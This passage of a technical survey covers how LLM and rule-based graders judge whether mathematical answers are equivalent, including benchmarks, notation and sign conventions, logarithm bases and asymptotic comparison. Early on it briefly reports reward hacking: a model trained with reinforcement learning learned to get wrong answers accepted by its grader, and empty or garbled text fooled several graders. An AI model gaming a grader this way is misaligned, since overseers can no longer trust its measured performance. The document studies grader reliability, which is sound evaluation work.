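The two untrained models rejected 41% to 49% of the correct answers in this group. Their recall on all answers would be much higher, because Math-Verify had already accepted the easy ones. The labels are also least certain here. GPT-4o's agreement with people was measured on easy and hard answers together, so it could be noticeably lower on the unusual forms that remain after the rules run.

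Using an LLM grader only for answers that the rules rejected raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. In reinforcement learning, the same setup with an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter grader raised the average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

Training a grader to recognise more correct answers did not always help reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that had better average precision and recall than the untrained version. When they used it for reinforcement learning, the model being trained found patterns that made the grader accept wrong answers, and the best average score was only 55.6%. In later tests, empty characters or garbled text fooled several graders. A grader's error rate on ordinary answers therefore doesn't predict its error rate on answers from a model trained to get answers past it.

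### A catalogue of grading mistakes

*CompassVerifier* built VerifierBench, a test for graders, from cases chosen to be hard to grade. It collected over 1.3 million responses from 53 models and had three Qwen2.5 models grade them. It discarded the responses on which the graders agreed, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the rest several times with different prompts. People labelled about 5,000 of the cases still in dispute. After further filtering, 2,817 cases remained.

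The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A grader that rejects most correct answers gets a low F1 score, even if it also reliably rejects incorrect ones.

| Grader | Multiple choice | Number | Formula | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 29.5 | 11.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 22.9 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 39.3 | 54.1 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 96.6 | 67.5 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
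| CompassVerifier-32B | 97.0 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

Formulas were the hardest type for every grader in the table. GPT-4o's accuracy on them was 67.2%, but its F1 score was only 11.0. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4o accepted only about seven correct formulas across 343 cases. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86 correct formulas, so at least that many were correct, and GPT-4o rejected more than nine in ten of them.

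This is close to a worst case because the graders had to give a verdict without working anything out first, and the selection had removed the easy answers. VerifierBench also leaves out numerical answers with an unclear tolerance.

The developers report that most disputed cases turned out to be incorrect answers, which suggests to them that LLM graders tend towards false positives. On formulas, however, GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error: at least 79 of its roughly 112 errors were false negatives. A grader can evidently be too lenient on one type of answer and too strict on another.

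The people who labelled the cases also wrote down their reasons, and the developers sorted these into more than 30 patterns of error. Several concern equivalence:

| Situation | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The answer looks very different from a complicated reference formula but simplifies to it, and the question did not ask for simplification | Correct |
| The question asks for a simplified formula, and the answer is equal to the reference but not fully simplified | Incorrect |
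| The question does not say whether to give a number or a formula, and the two answers have the same value | Correct |
| The question requires a particular format, and the answer is equal to the reference but ignores the format | Incorrect |
| Two intervals have the same endpoints but differ in whether they include them | Incorrect |
| The reference lists several possible answers, the question does not ask for all of them, and the response gives one | Correct |
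| The question asks for every answer, and the response gives only one | Incorrect |

Most of these verdicts depend on the wording of the question, so the grader needs to see it.

The developers used the catalogue to train CompassVerifier, a family of graders built on Qwen2.5 models. They turned recurring errors into templates for new training examples. For formulas, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each reference answer in one to three other forms, and a computer algebra system checked that the new forms were equivalent. The check is sensible, but it probably means the training examples contain few equivalences that computer algebra cannot confirm.

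Without the extra formulas or the error templates, the 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 79.8 on VerifierBench. The formulas alone raised it to 82.8, the templates alone to 82.0, and both together to 83.4.

CompassVerifier's advantage was smaller on Principia VerifyBench, an outside benchmark. The largest CompassVerifier agreed with the human labels in 91.66% of cases, slightly less often than the untrained Qwen3-4B. The smallest CompassVerifier rejected 26 of the 75 equivalent answers. One likely reason is that general-purpose models do much better when they can reason before giving a verdict, which VerifierBench did not allow. CompassVerifier may also have learned the conventions of its own developers, who wrote both the catalogue and the test.

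### Simpler answers and handwritten work

A grader has little to misjudge when answers are whole numbers. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 in *KCSAT-ML* to grade answers to mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. To check its grading, they also used fixed rules to grade responses to the 227 questions with integer answers. The rules extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and the two sets of grades matched for 99.31% of those.

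Most of the 483 disagreements were about which answer to extract from the response. When the answer was in a box or was the entire response, GPT-5 and the rules disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements came from responses without a clearly marked final answer, where the rules often extracted an intermediate result from a long solution.

The 99.31% therefore shows that GPT-5 reliably finds and compares whole numbers. It is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 judges equivalence, because Park and colleagues did not run the check on the other 112 questions, many of which have fractions or expressions as answers. They note that those are the questions they needed an LLM grader for.

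A weaker grader with a poor prompt can fail on school arithmetic. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) had five models each solve 110 college algebra problems and used GPT-4 to compare the results with answers from a tutoring program. They asked GPT-4 whether one answer equals the other and told it to "Just say True or False (nothing else)". People who checked the verdicts judged 25 of them wrong. GPT-4 had marked 2/4 as not equal to 0.5, and √4 as not equal to 2. It had also treated "x" and "*" as different when both meant multiplication.

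The paper gives the error rate as 6.3%, but 25 out of 550 responses is 4.5%. It also lists (3 + 6) × 2 and 3 + (6 × 2) as an example of a pair that GPT-4 wrongly judged to be different, but the first equals 18 and the second equals 15.

An LLM grading handwritten work has to read the page before it can compare answers. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographs of 600 submissions from two university courses. Instructors had already graded the submissions against rubrics, which list separate points to check. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the instructors on 95% of rubric items.

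Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to transcription, often caused by blurred or rotated photographs. Gemini sometimes read a correct answer that was not on the page. The 87% appears to be an unweighted average over the five questions. Weighting each question by its number of errors gives about 75%.

Some of the remaining errors did concern equivalence. One question asked for error and residual vectors without fixing their sign, so the rubric explicitly accepted a vector or its negative. GPT-5.1 still rejected some correct answers with the opposite sign, while the other two models handled them consistently. In other cases, a student gave a rounded decimal instead of an exact fraction, and the grader miscalculated the conversion and marked the answer wrong.

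### What makes the rates differ

Reported error rates depend most on how the researchers selected the cases. Principia VerifyBench, VerifierBench and the audit of Omni-MATH-2 concentrate on disputed answers, so their figures are useful for comparing graders but far too high as estimates for everyday grading. The Korean and tutoring studies did not select for difficulty, so their rates are closer to what a user would see on similar questions.

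Grading accuracy depends more on the type of answer than on the difficulty of the question. A whole-number answer is easy to grade once the grader has found it, even if the problem is hard, but a routine integral can have several correct answers that look unrelated. Hard problems have more complicated answers on average, which probably explains part of the growing gap between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini.

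The grader and its prompt can matter more than both of these factors. GPT-4 made more errors on college algebra (4.5%) than GPT-5 mini appears to have made on olympiad problems (about 1%, although this figure is a minimum). GPT-5 mini is a newer model that can reason before it answers, and it was given the question. GPT-4 was given only the two answers and had to reply in one word. These differences all favor GPT-5 mini, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each one contributes. Many of the graders with the worst results, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are several generations old, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of current models.

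### When the reference answer is incomplete

If the reference answer is wrong, a grader that judges equivalence perfectly can still reject a correct answer. Ballon and colleagues describe a problem from a US team selection test that asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that there are infinitely many and gave a rule for generating them.

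The reference answer is incomplete because it omits (9, 2), for which mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is 5 × 17.

The rest follow from the same equation. Whenever the division works, the quotient turns out to be 5, so

m² − 5nm + n² + 5 = 0

For a fixed n, this is a quadratic in m whose roots add up to 5n, so if m is one root, 5n − m is the other. Starting from (1, 2), this gives 5 × 2 − 1 = 9 and the pair (9, 2). Swapping the numbers and repeating the step gives 5 × 9 − 2 = 43 and the pair (43, 9), and so on without end. The reference solution proves that the smallest pair must contain a 1, but then applies this to every pair.

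GPT-5 mini followed its prompt, which told it to treat the reference answer as correct, and rejected GPT-5's answer for including pairs that the reference did not list. Omni-Judge accepted the answer because the four listed pairs were among those GPT-5 had described. That is a bad reason, since it would also make "all pairs of positive integers" correct.

There is a case for letting a grader overrule the reference answer. Faulty references are common enough to matter, and the mathematicians found them in 11 of the 100 disagreements they examined. They hurt the strongest models most, because those models are the most likely to find solutions missing from the reference. Checking an answer can also be much easier than solving the problem. For example, a grader can test the pair (9, 2) with one division, while finding every pair requires a proof.

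The main argument against letting a grader overrule the reference is that most answers that differ from the reference are wrong. In a made-up example, 1,000 answers do not match their references, and the reference is at fault in 20 cases. A grader that correctly overrules the reference in 15 of those 20 cases, but also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 980 answers, corrects 15 verdicts and makes 49 correct ones wrong. Reinforcement learning would make this worse by rewarding responses that persuade the grader that the reference is wrong. Benchmark scores would also depend on how well the grader can solve the problems, which a reference answer is meant to prevent.

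A counterexample makes it safer for a grader to overrule the reference answer. The pair (9, 2) proves that the reference answer is incomplete, but GPT-5's answer may be incomplete too. A grader that finds such a pair therefore has good reason to withhold a verdict and send the problem to a person, but not yet to mark GPT-5's answer correct.

VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and reference answers, and for responses that are cut off or repetitive. General-purpose models used it poorly. When graders had to choose among all three labels, GPT-4o's average F1 score was 60.0, compared with 88.3 for CompassVerifier-32B. Ballon and colleagues also recommend allowing more than two verdicts and using several graders on contested answers. Several graders would still miss a faulty reference answer if they all followed it. The mn − 1 problem came to light only because Omni-Judge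 did not follow the reference, which put the answer among the disagreements that the mathematicians could sample.

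## Notation conventions that change a verdict

A correct reference answer can still mislead a grader if it relies on a convention that the question doesn't mention. The same decimal number can be written as 3.14 or 3,14, and a grader that treats these as different marks a correct answer wrong. A symbol can also have more than one meaning. Physicists use different sign conventions for p², the square of a particle's momentum in relativity, and the base of log varies by field. A grader can then reject an answer that is right under the convention it uses, or accept a wrong answer that happens to look like the reference.

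### Different symbols with one meaning

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies correct answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. The taxonomy therefore doesn't record mistakes by LLM graders, and two language models had to accept each answer before it was included. Notation was the third most common cause of rejection, after differences in wording and formatting. The table shows some of the rejected answers beside their reference answers.

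| Difference | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or inequality | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Ratio or fraction | 2:1 | 2/1 |
| Combined or separate solutions | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Vector | a column with entries −7, 16, 5 | (−7, 16, 5) |
| Decimal mark | 3.14 | 3,14 |
| List separator | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Letter for an arbitrary integer | … + πk | … + nπ |

An LLM grader that can see the question should accept all of these, but LLM graders sometimes misjudge notation. In the college algebra study, for example, GPT-4 failed to match "x" with "*" as a multiplication sign.

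Each pair is equivalent only if the question rules out other readings. In the table, 3,14 is a single number, but elsewhere in the taxonomy the comma separates two numbers, where Xu and colleagues pair the reference answer 1,3 with "1 and 3". A rule that turned every comma between digits into a decimal point would fix the first case and break the second. (1, 3) can be a point or an open interval. A 2:1 ratio of boys to girls can be written as 2/1, but the fraction of children who are boys is 2/3. The taxonomy also pairs x₁ with x¹, which is harmless if the superscript is only a label and wrong if it is an exponent.

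### The sign of p²

In relativity, a particle's energy E and momentum **p** together form its four-momentum, p. To square it, physicists give the energy part and the momentum part opposite signs, but they don't all give the minus sign to the same part. The choice is known as the metric signature. For a free particle of mass m, in units where the speed of light is 1:

- mostly-minus signature (+ − − −): p² = E² − |**p**|² = m²
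- mostly-plus signature (− + + +): p² = −E² + |**p**|² = −m²

If E = 5 and |**p**| = 4, the mass is 3 under both signatures, but p² is 9 with a mostly-minus metric and −9 with a mostly-plus one. Both signatures are in current use. *Gravitational scattering amplitudes from curved space* (2026) uses mostly minus, while *Geometries of Quantum Field Theories* (2026) uses mostly plus and describes it as relatively common in work on supersymmetry.

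Suppose a question asks "What is p² for a free particle of mass m?" and the reference answer is m², which assumes the mostly-minus signature. A response that uses the mostly-plus signature and answers −m² is correct, although −m² would be wrong under the reference's convention. If another response states that it uses the mostly-plus signature but gets m² through a sign error, almost any grader will accept it because it matches the reference exactly, even though it is wrong under the stated convention.

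The difference is harder to spot in longer formulas. The propagator of a simple particle, which describes how it travels between two points, is i/(p² − m²) in the mostly-minus signature and −i/(p² + m²) in the mostly-plus one, leaving out a small imaginary term. These are the same function of E and **p**. For example, both equal i/5 when E = 5, |**p**| = 4 and m = 2. (A free particle of that mass could not have this energy and momentum, but the propagator still applies.) A numerical test that substituted the same value for p² in both formulas would reject a correct answer. The test should substitute values for E and **p**, then calculate p² using each answer's signature.

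Engineering has similar sign choices. A current of 2 A becomes −2 A if a student draws the reference arrow the other way. The LLM grading prompt in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (2025) requires final answers to have the correct sign. This is reasonable if the problem shows the arrow, but unfair if students choose the direction themselves.

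### The Fourier transform of a Gaussian

A Fourier transform rewrites a function of position x as a function of wave number k. Two common definitions differ only in a constant factor:

- without a prefactor: F(k) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx
- with a prefactor: F(k) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx

Both integrals run over all real x. Take the Gaussian f(x) = e^(−x²/2). Completing the square in the exponent gives

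−x²/2 − ikx = −(x + ik)²/2 − k²/2

The part with x integrates to √(2π), leaving the factor e^(−k²/2). The transform is therefore √(2π) e^(−k²/2) under the first definition and e^(−k²/2) under the second. Both are equally correct because the inverse transform compensates with a prefactor of 1/(2π) in the first case and 1/√(2π) in the second.

If the question gives no definition and the reference answer is e^(−k²/2), a grader may reject √(2π) e^(−k²/2) for being too large by a factor of about 2.5. It may also accept e^(−k²/2) from a response that states the first definition but drops the factor of √(2π). The grader could catch that mistake by checking k = 0, where the first definition gives the area under the Gaussian, √(2π) or about 2.507, and the response's formula gives 1. But it can only do this if it reads the definition in the response, and many graders compare only the extracted final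 answers.

### Units, percentages and angles

Units are also a convention, but an answer such as "600 nm" includes its unit. If both answers have units, the grader only needs to convert one of them. Even so, *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) lists 600 nm and 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m, which are equal, among the cases that existing grading frameworks misjudged.

Converting units can also make a grader treat different quantities as equal. The gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose, both reduce to joules per kilogram, but the sievert accounts for how harmful the type of radiation is. One gray of alpha particles counts as 20 sieverts. *MedPhysBench* (2026) uses a rule-based checker that converts units but treats grays and sieverts as different quantities.

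Published prompts for LLM graders vary in how lenient they are about missing units. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) tells its grader to accept any numerically correct answer without units, such as 16 for 16 km. The circuit homework prompt sometimes excuses missing units, especially in topics such as frequency responses. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), which also covers circuit problems, tells the grader to deduct points only if a student clearly gives a wrong unit, such as amperes for a voltage.

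Accepting a number without a unit does no harm if the question names the unit. If the question only asks "how far?", 16 doesn't specify a distance. In practice, a lenient grader treats every bare number as being in the reference answer's unit. When the reference is 16 km, it will accept 16 and reject 16,000, although a model that worked in metres could have correctly reached 16,000.

The prompt from Feng and colleagues also gives conflicting instructions, telling the grader not to verify units but to convert values to another unit when needed. When the grader compares 16 miles with 16 km, the first instruction leads it to accept the answer and the second to reject it, since 16 miles is about 25.7 km. Their grader can call a unit converter, but it can enter the wrong number. In one published case, the response was −7.00 kJ/mol and the reference was 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. The grader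 converted 7.00 without its minus sign, got 4.37 × 10²² and correctly rejected the answer. The same mistake would have led it to accept −8.78 kJ/mol, which has the right magnitude but the wrong sign.

LLM graders can also be too strict. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models all gave zero to some answers that a human marker had given full marks. Some of these answers differed from the textbook value by an amount that normal rounding or unit conversion could explain. The number of such zero-scored answers rose slightly, from 9 to 12, when the models were given the correct solution, though one might expect it to fall.

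Whether a percent sign matters depends on the question. If it asks for a percentage, 20 and 20% are the same answer, but if it asks for a probability, 20% means 0.2 and 20 is impossible. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that a multiple-choice version of MATH listed "20" and "20%" as separate options, so a model could choose an equivalent answer and lose the point.

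In mathematics, an angle written without a unit is normally in radians, but people often leave out the degree sign. Xu and colleagues count 18.8 as correct when the reference is 18.8°, although 18.8 radians would be about 1,077°. That is sensible if the problem is in degrees. A response of 0.328 is harder to grade because it is correct in radians but doesn't match the reference number. Grading it requires guessing the missing unit before converting. Not every mix-up between degrees and radians should be excused, though. If a question asks for the sine of 30 degrees, an answer of −0.988 comes from a calculator in radian mode and is wrong.

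### Two disputes over conventions

One question in LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The reference answer comes from the usual formula, √(8 × (−10)) = √(−80) = 4i√5, and LiveBench's rule-based checker marks "undefined" incorrect. JudgeBench, a test in which LLM graders choose the better of two responses, uses the same verdict, so a grader that prefers "undefined" loses a point.

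Land and Bikel found this item by fitting a statistical model to the answers of 114 models and looking for questions on which stronger models tended to disagree with the stored label. They classed it as a choice of convention, not a labelling error. There is a good case for "undefined" because geometric means are normally defined for positive numbers, and a mean should lie between the numbers it averages, which 4i√5 does not. But "compute" suggests that a value exists, and the formula gives one. The reference answer also depends on a second convention about which square root to take, since −4i√5 squares to −80 too.

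Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *PHYRD* a dispute over a theoretical physics problem that required "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N". The phrase can mean differentiating with respect to N or with respect to log N, and the results differ by a factor of N. They accepted both if the answer stated its convention and used it consistently. Their policy is to apply such decisions to every model.

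The ruling suggests a general rule. An answer that differs from the reference because of a convention is correct if:

- the question leaves the convention open
- the answer states which convention it uses
- it keeps to that convention throughout
- the result is right under that convention

The first condition matters because a question can fix one convention and leave others open. For example, another problem in the benchmark, about gravitons, defines its antisymmetrisation bracket without a factor of one half, but Zhang and colleagues accept alternative conventions for polarisation and overall phase.

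Under this rule, −m² and √(2π) e^(−k²/2) are both correct if the response includes the signature or definition it uses. Both answers to the geometric-mean question also pass, because one is explicitly restricted to the real numbers and the other explicitly extends to the complex numbers. There would then be no basis for ranking one above the other in JudgeBench.

Published prompts for LLM graders include parts of the rule. *Physics* (2025) instructs the grader to accept an answer that equals the reference after applying a convention stated in the response. This works for −m², but not for "undefined", which no conversion can turn into 4i√5. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) instead requires "the convention fixed by the problem". If a question specifies the mostly-minus signature and a response declares mostly plus and answers −m², a grader following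 the first prompt literally would accept the answer, while one following the second would reject it. Rejection seems right, because someone who specified a signature probably intends to use the result in other formulas that depend on that signature.

### An answer that states no convention

Suppose a question asks for the Fourier transform of e^(−x²/2) without defining the transform. The reference answer is √(2π) e^(−k²/2), and the response is only e^(−k²/2). The response may come from a correct calculation using the definition with a 1/√(2π) prefactor, or from a mistake using the definition without it.

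The rule gives no credit, and neither does the prompt in *Physics*, under which an unstated convention cannot make a wrong answer correct. Otherwise, graders would excuse every factor or sign that some convention could explain, and they would miss many real errors. In the p² example, they would always accept both m² and −m².

But the grader applies the rule unevenly, since it would have accepted √(2π) e^(−k²/2) without a definition. A response has to define its convention only when that convention differs from the answer key's, so a benchmark with many such questions partly measures whether a model defaults to the key's conventions.

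*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a more lenient rule-based checker. For each quantity, it accepts any value on a list that includes legitimate alternatives in sign or convention. The checker therefore doesn't penalise answers that leave their convention unstated, but it also passes a sign error that produces another listed value.

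A grader should check the working before rejecting an answer that doesn't state its convention. An integral written with 1/√(2π) in front shows the convention without naming it, and d/dN shows which derivative is meant. If the working doesn't make the convention clear either, the fairest course is to withhold the verdict and correct the question, which also failed to specify it.

When a question doesn't specify a convention, a model can also give the answer under each one, such as "m² in the mostly-minus signature, −m² in the mostly-plus one". This is arguably the best answer to the p² question, but under the *Physics* prompt the grader must reject responses that give several different candidate answers for one result. That rule prevents models from listing guesses, but here it would penalise a model for addressing an ambiguity in the question.

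## When ln and log are interchangeable in asymptotic expressions

Questions also often leave out the base of a logarithm, but in asymptotic answers the base doesn't always matter. An asymptotic expression describes how a quantity behaves as a variable tends to a limit, such as n growing without bound. For a question about how fast a sorting program's running time grows, n log n and n ln n are the same answer, whatever the base of the log. But for a question about roughly how many comparisons the program makes, the two can differ by 44%, as they do when log is base 2.

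### What log means without a base

Pure mathematicians usually write log for the natural logarithm (base e, about 2.718). Computer scientists often mean base 2, because many algorithms work by halving. School texts and much of engineering use log for base 10 and ln for base e. For n = 1,000, log n is about 6.91 in base e, about 9.97 in base 2, and exactly 3 in base 10.

Authors rarely say which base they mean by log. *O-Forge* (Khaitan and Ganesh, 2025), a paper on proving asymptotic inequalities, estimates the number of primes up to x by integrating 1/log t from 2 to x. It gives no base, but the estimate is right only with the natural logarithm.

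The international standard for mathematical symbols, ISO 80000-2 (ISO, 2019), is mainly for the natural sciences and technology, and it avoids the ambiguity by giving each common base its own symbol. In *Adopt ISO syntax for logarithmic functions*, a user asking a software project to adopt these symbols lists ln for base e, lg for base 10 and lb for base 2. The user also complains that computer scientists write lg for base 2, so lg can also be ambiguous.

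In most software, log is the natural logarithm. In *sympy returns log instead of ln*, the user vic asked why SymPy had returned log(3) instead of ln(3). The reply quoted SymPy's documentation, which describes log as the natural logarithm and ln as another name for it. Wolfram's *Log* documents the same convention for the Wolfram Language, and INGInious' *General conventions* does so for a platform that grades student exercises. Esri's *Calculating logarithm mathematical operation returns unexpected result* (2023) is a support page for mapping software users who expected base 10 instead.

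SymPy's LaTeX parser is an exception. In the version 1.9 source code, it reads `\log` without a base as base 10 and `\ln` as base e. Log could therefore have a different base in SymPy depending on whether a program called the function directly or parsed a LaTeX answer. In a rule-based checker built on that parser, `\log x` and `\ln x` would differ by a factor of 2.303. SymPy's *Parsing* documentation for version 1.14 calls LaTeX parsing experimental and lists `\log` as supported without giving its base. Developers can check the base by parsing `\log(100)`, which should evaluate to 2 in base 10 and about 4.605 in base e.

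### Definitions of O, Θ and ~

Let f and g be functions that are positive for large n.

- f = O(g) means that there are positive constants C and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ C · g(n) for every n ≥ n₀.
- f = Θ(g) means that f = O(g) and g = O(f), so for large n, f lies between two constant multiples of g.
- f ~ g means that f(n)/g(n) tends to 1 as n grows.

For example, 3n² + n is O(n³), Θ(n²) and ~ 3n². The same definitions apply at other limits, such as a parameter ε going to zero.

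O gives only an upper bound, so it is true but unhelpful to say that a program taking n log n steps runs in O(n⁵) time. People who ask for a running time in O notation normally want the tightest bound. A grader should therefore treat two answers to such a question as equivalent only if one is Θ of the other, unless the question allows any valid bound.

### When the base makes a difference

The change-of-base formula is

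log_b n = ln n / ln b

For b = 2, the divisor ln b is about 0.693, so log₂ n ≈ 1.443 ln n. This makes n log₂ n and n ln n equivalent under Θ, which ignores constant factors, but not under ~, which requires their ratio to approach 1.

Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, makes ~ 2n ln n comparisons on average, or about 1.39n log₂ n. An answer of 2n log₂ n has the right order of growth but is 44% too high. The coefficient 2 in the reference answer suggests that the question asks for a ~ approximation, even if the symbol never appears.

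A constant factor has a much larger effect inside an exponent. Karatsuba's method multiplies two long numbers by doing three multiplications of half the length. For n-digit numbers, log₂ n rounds of halving leave 3^(log₂ n) single-digit multiplications, which equals n^(log₂ 3), or about n^1.585. Writing n^(ln 3) instead lowers the exponent to about 1.099. The two expressions differ by a factor of n^0.486, which is about 830 for n = 1,000,000 and grows without bound, so they are different even under Θ.

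The same happens with exp(√(log n)), though much more slowly. Changing the logarithm's base from e to 2 multiplies the exponent by √1.443, or about 1.201. This multiplies the whole expression by about exp(0.201√(ln n)), which also grows without limit.

In all these cases, we can compare two expressions f and g using D = ln f − ln g, since f/g = e^D. f = Θ(g) exactly when D stays bounded for large n, and f ~ g exactly when D tends to 0. For n log₂ n and n ln n, D is a constant 0.367. For n^(log₂ 3) and n^(ln 3), D is 0.486 ln n, which is unbounded.

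In a nested logarithm, the inner and outer bases have different effects. Changing the inner base only adds a constant:

ln(log₂ n) = ln(ln n / ln 2) = ln ln n + 0.367

Changing the inner logarithm of ln ln n from base e to base 2 adds a constant of about 0.367. This constant becomes negligible relative to ln ln n as n grows, so the two expressions are equivalent even under ~. Changing the outer logarithm from base e to base 2 multiplies the expression by about 1.443, which matters under ~ but not under Θ.

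In a ratio of logarithms, the base can cancel. For example, log 3 / log 2 is 1.585 in every base, provided both logarithms use the same one, so n^(log 3/log 2) is a safe way to write Karatsuba's running time. For the same reason, log(n!) ~ n log n is true in any base. Changing log n / log log n from natural logarithms to base 2 introduces a factor of 1.443 in both the numerator and the denominator, which cancels, and leaves a constant added to the denominator. That constant becomes negligible as n grows, so the base doesn't matter under ~.

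### A decision procedure

A grader can often reach a verdict without knowing which base an answer uses:

1. Decide whether the question asks for an exact expression, for ~ or for Θ. "Leading-order behaviour" or a stated coefficient usually means ~, and "order of growth" means Θ.
2. Replace every log that has no base with ln divided by an unknown constant, ln b, using the same b throughout each answer.
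3. Compare the two answers under the relation from step 1, using D for ~ and Θ.
4. If the verdict is the same for every plausible base, return it. If it depends on b, look for the base in the question, then in the response's working, then in the usual convention of the field.

The table shows what happens when the base changes from e to 2 throughout an expression.

| Expression | Effect of the change | Equivalent under Θ? | Equivalent under ~? |
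|---|---|---|---|
| n log n | Multiplies it by 1.44 | Yes | No |
| (log n)³ | Multiplies it by 3.00 | Yes | No |
| n + log n | Changes only the smaller term | Yes | Yes |
| log log n | Multiplies it by a factor that tends to 1.44 | Yes | No |
| log n / log log n | Multiplies it by a factor that tends to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| n^(log 3) | Multiplies it by n^0.49 | No | No |
| exp(√(log n)) | Multiplies it by exp(0.20√(ln n)) | No | No |
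| n^(log 3 / log 2) | None | Yes | Yes |
| n^(1/log n) | Changes it from e to 2 | Yes | No |

The expression in the last row is a constant in any base, so it isn't safe to assume that the base matters whenever a logarithm appears in an exponent.

A hypothetical grader that treats log and ln as different functions would reject Θ(n ln n) when the reference answer is Θ(n log n), which is a false negative whatever the base of the log. It would also reject x/log x as an estimate of the number of primes up to x when the reference answer is x/ln x. The base matters here, but number theorists normally use log for the natural logarithm, so the answer is correct unless the response shows that log means something else.

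The second grader applies the rule that changing the base only changes a constant factor, so it accepts every swap. It grades Θ(n ln n) correctly, but it also wrongly accepts n^(ln 3) for n^(log₂ 3) and 2n log₂ n for 2n ln n. On ordinary running-time questions, this grader would probably make fewer mistakes than the first, because the logarithm is usually just a factor. It would do worse in applied mathematics, where answers tend to include coefficients.

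### Why a numerical check can mislead

Asymptotic expressions describe a limit, but a computer can only test particular values. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes up to x is ~ x/ln x. There are 78,498 primes below 10⁶, but x/ln x gives only 72,382, which is 7.8% too low. A check at x = 10⁶ that allowed a 5% error would therefore reject a correct formula.

The check can also accept a wrong formula. The last column below uses x/12.74, made up to fit the first row.

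| x | Primes up to x | x/ln x | x/12.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,493 |
| 10⁹ | 50.85 million | 48.25 million | 78.49 million |
| 10¹² | 37.61 billion | 36.19 billion | 78.49 billion |

At x = 10⁶ the made-up formula is off by only five primes, but at 10¹² it is more than twice the true count. The correct formula improves slowly and is still 3.8% too low at 10¹². The trend in the ratio over several values of x is therefore more informative than its size at any one value.

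Even the trend can be hard to see. Changing the logarithm in exp(√(log n)) from base e to base 2 increases the value by a factor of 2.1 at n = 10⁶ and 2.9 at n = 10¹². A grader checking only this range could easily mistake the factor for a constant and call the two versions equivalent under Θ. By contrast, ln(log₂ n) and ln ln n are equivalent under ~, but they still differ by about 7% at n = 10¹⁰⁰. Computing D symbolically settles both cases in a line or two.

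### How benchmarks have graded asymptotic answers

*HARDMATH* (Fan, Martinson and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,466 problems based on a graduate course in asymptotic methods. It checks final answers automatically and also uses GPT-4o to grade three kinds of problem against an answer key. The grading prompts never mention Θ or ~. One requires a formula to match the key "exactly", and another gives full credit for a match and none for an answer that is "completely wrong".

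That second prompt doesn't cover every response, because the answer key is approximate. One sample problem asks for approximations to the integral of 1/(ε + 2x⁶ + 2x⁹ + 5x¹¹ + 5x¹³) from 0 to 56. For small ε, the key's answer is 0.89/ε^(5/6), which estimates the area under the curve as its height times its width. The 2x⁶ term dominates the other powers of x in this limit, and integrating 1/(ε + 2x⁶) exactly gives 0.93/ε^(5/6). The key is therefore correct under Θ but not under ~. A response with the more accurate coefficient doesn't match the key but isn't completely wrong, so the prompt doesn't determine its grade.

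GPT-4o's published verdicts are mixed. It correctly accepted ε^(−3/4)/6^(1/4) for 0.64/ε^0.75. In another case, the key was −0.004e^(0.89x)/x and the response was roughly −0.017e^(0.89x). The two differ by a factor that grows with x, so they are not equivalent even under Θ. GPT-4o gave half credit and described the response as having "a different coefficient", but missed the more serious error, the omitted division by x.

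People checked a subset of the grades. Their corrections changed the average score for each combination of model, prompting method and problem type by at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, except for one reduction of 0.15. These averages don't show how many individual grades were wrong, because increases and decreases can cancel. The published sample answers contain powers and exponentials but no logarithms, so they provide no evidence about ln and log.

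Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the LLM grader with a rule-based checker for the 211 problems in *HARDMath2*, arguing that an LLM's grades depend too much on the model and prompt. The checker converts each final answer to a SymPy expression, gives every variable a random value between 1 and 2, and accepts the answer if its value is close enough to that of the reference. The conversion uses a SymPy function in which log means the natural logarithm, so the checker probably treats `\log` and `\ln` as the same, although the paper doesn't specify this.

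Roggeveen and colleagues recognise that different formulas can be valid approximations to the same quantity, but their test doesn't handle this well. It compares formulas at values between 1 and 2, which are neither very large nor very small. In one sample problem, the reference answer is 1/(256x⁴) as x grows. The solution first derives 1/(256(x − 1)⁴), which is equivalent under ~. But at x = 1.5 this expression is 81 times the reference answer, so a model that gave it as the final answer would fail. The test checks whether two formulas are the same function, which works for questions with only one acceptable form, and the developers did ask students to write such questions.

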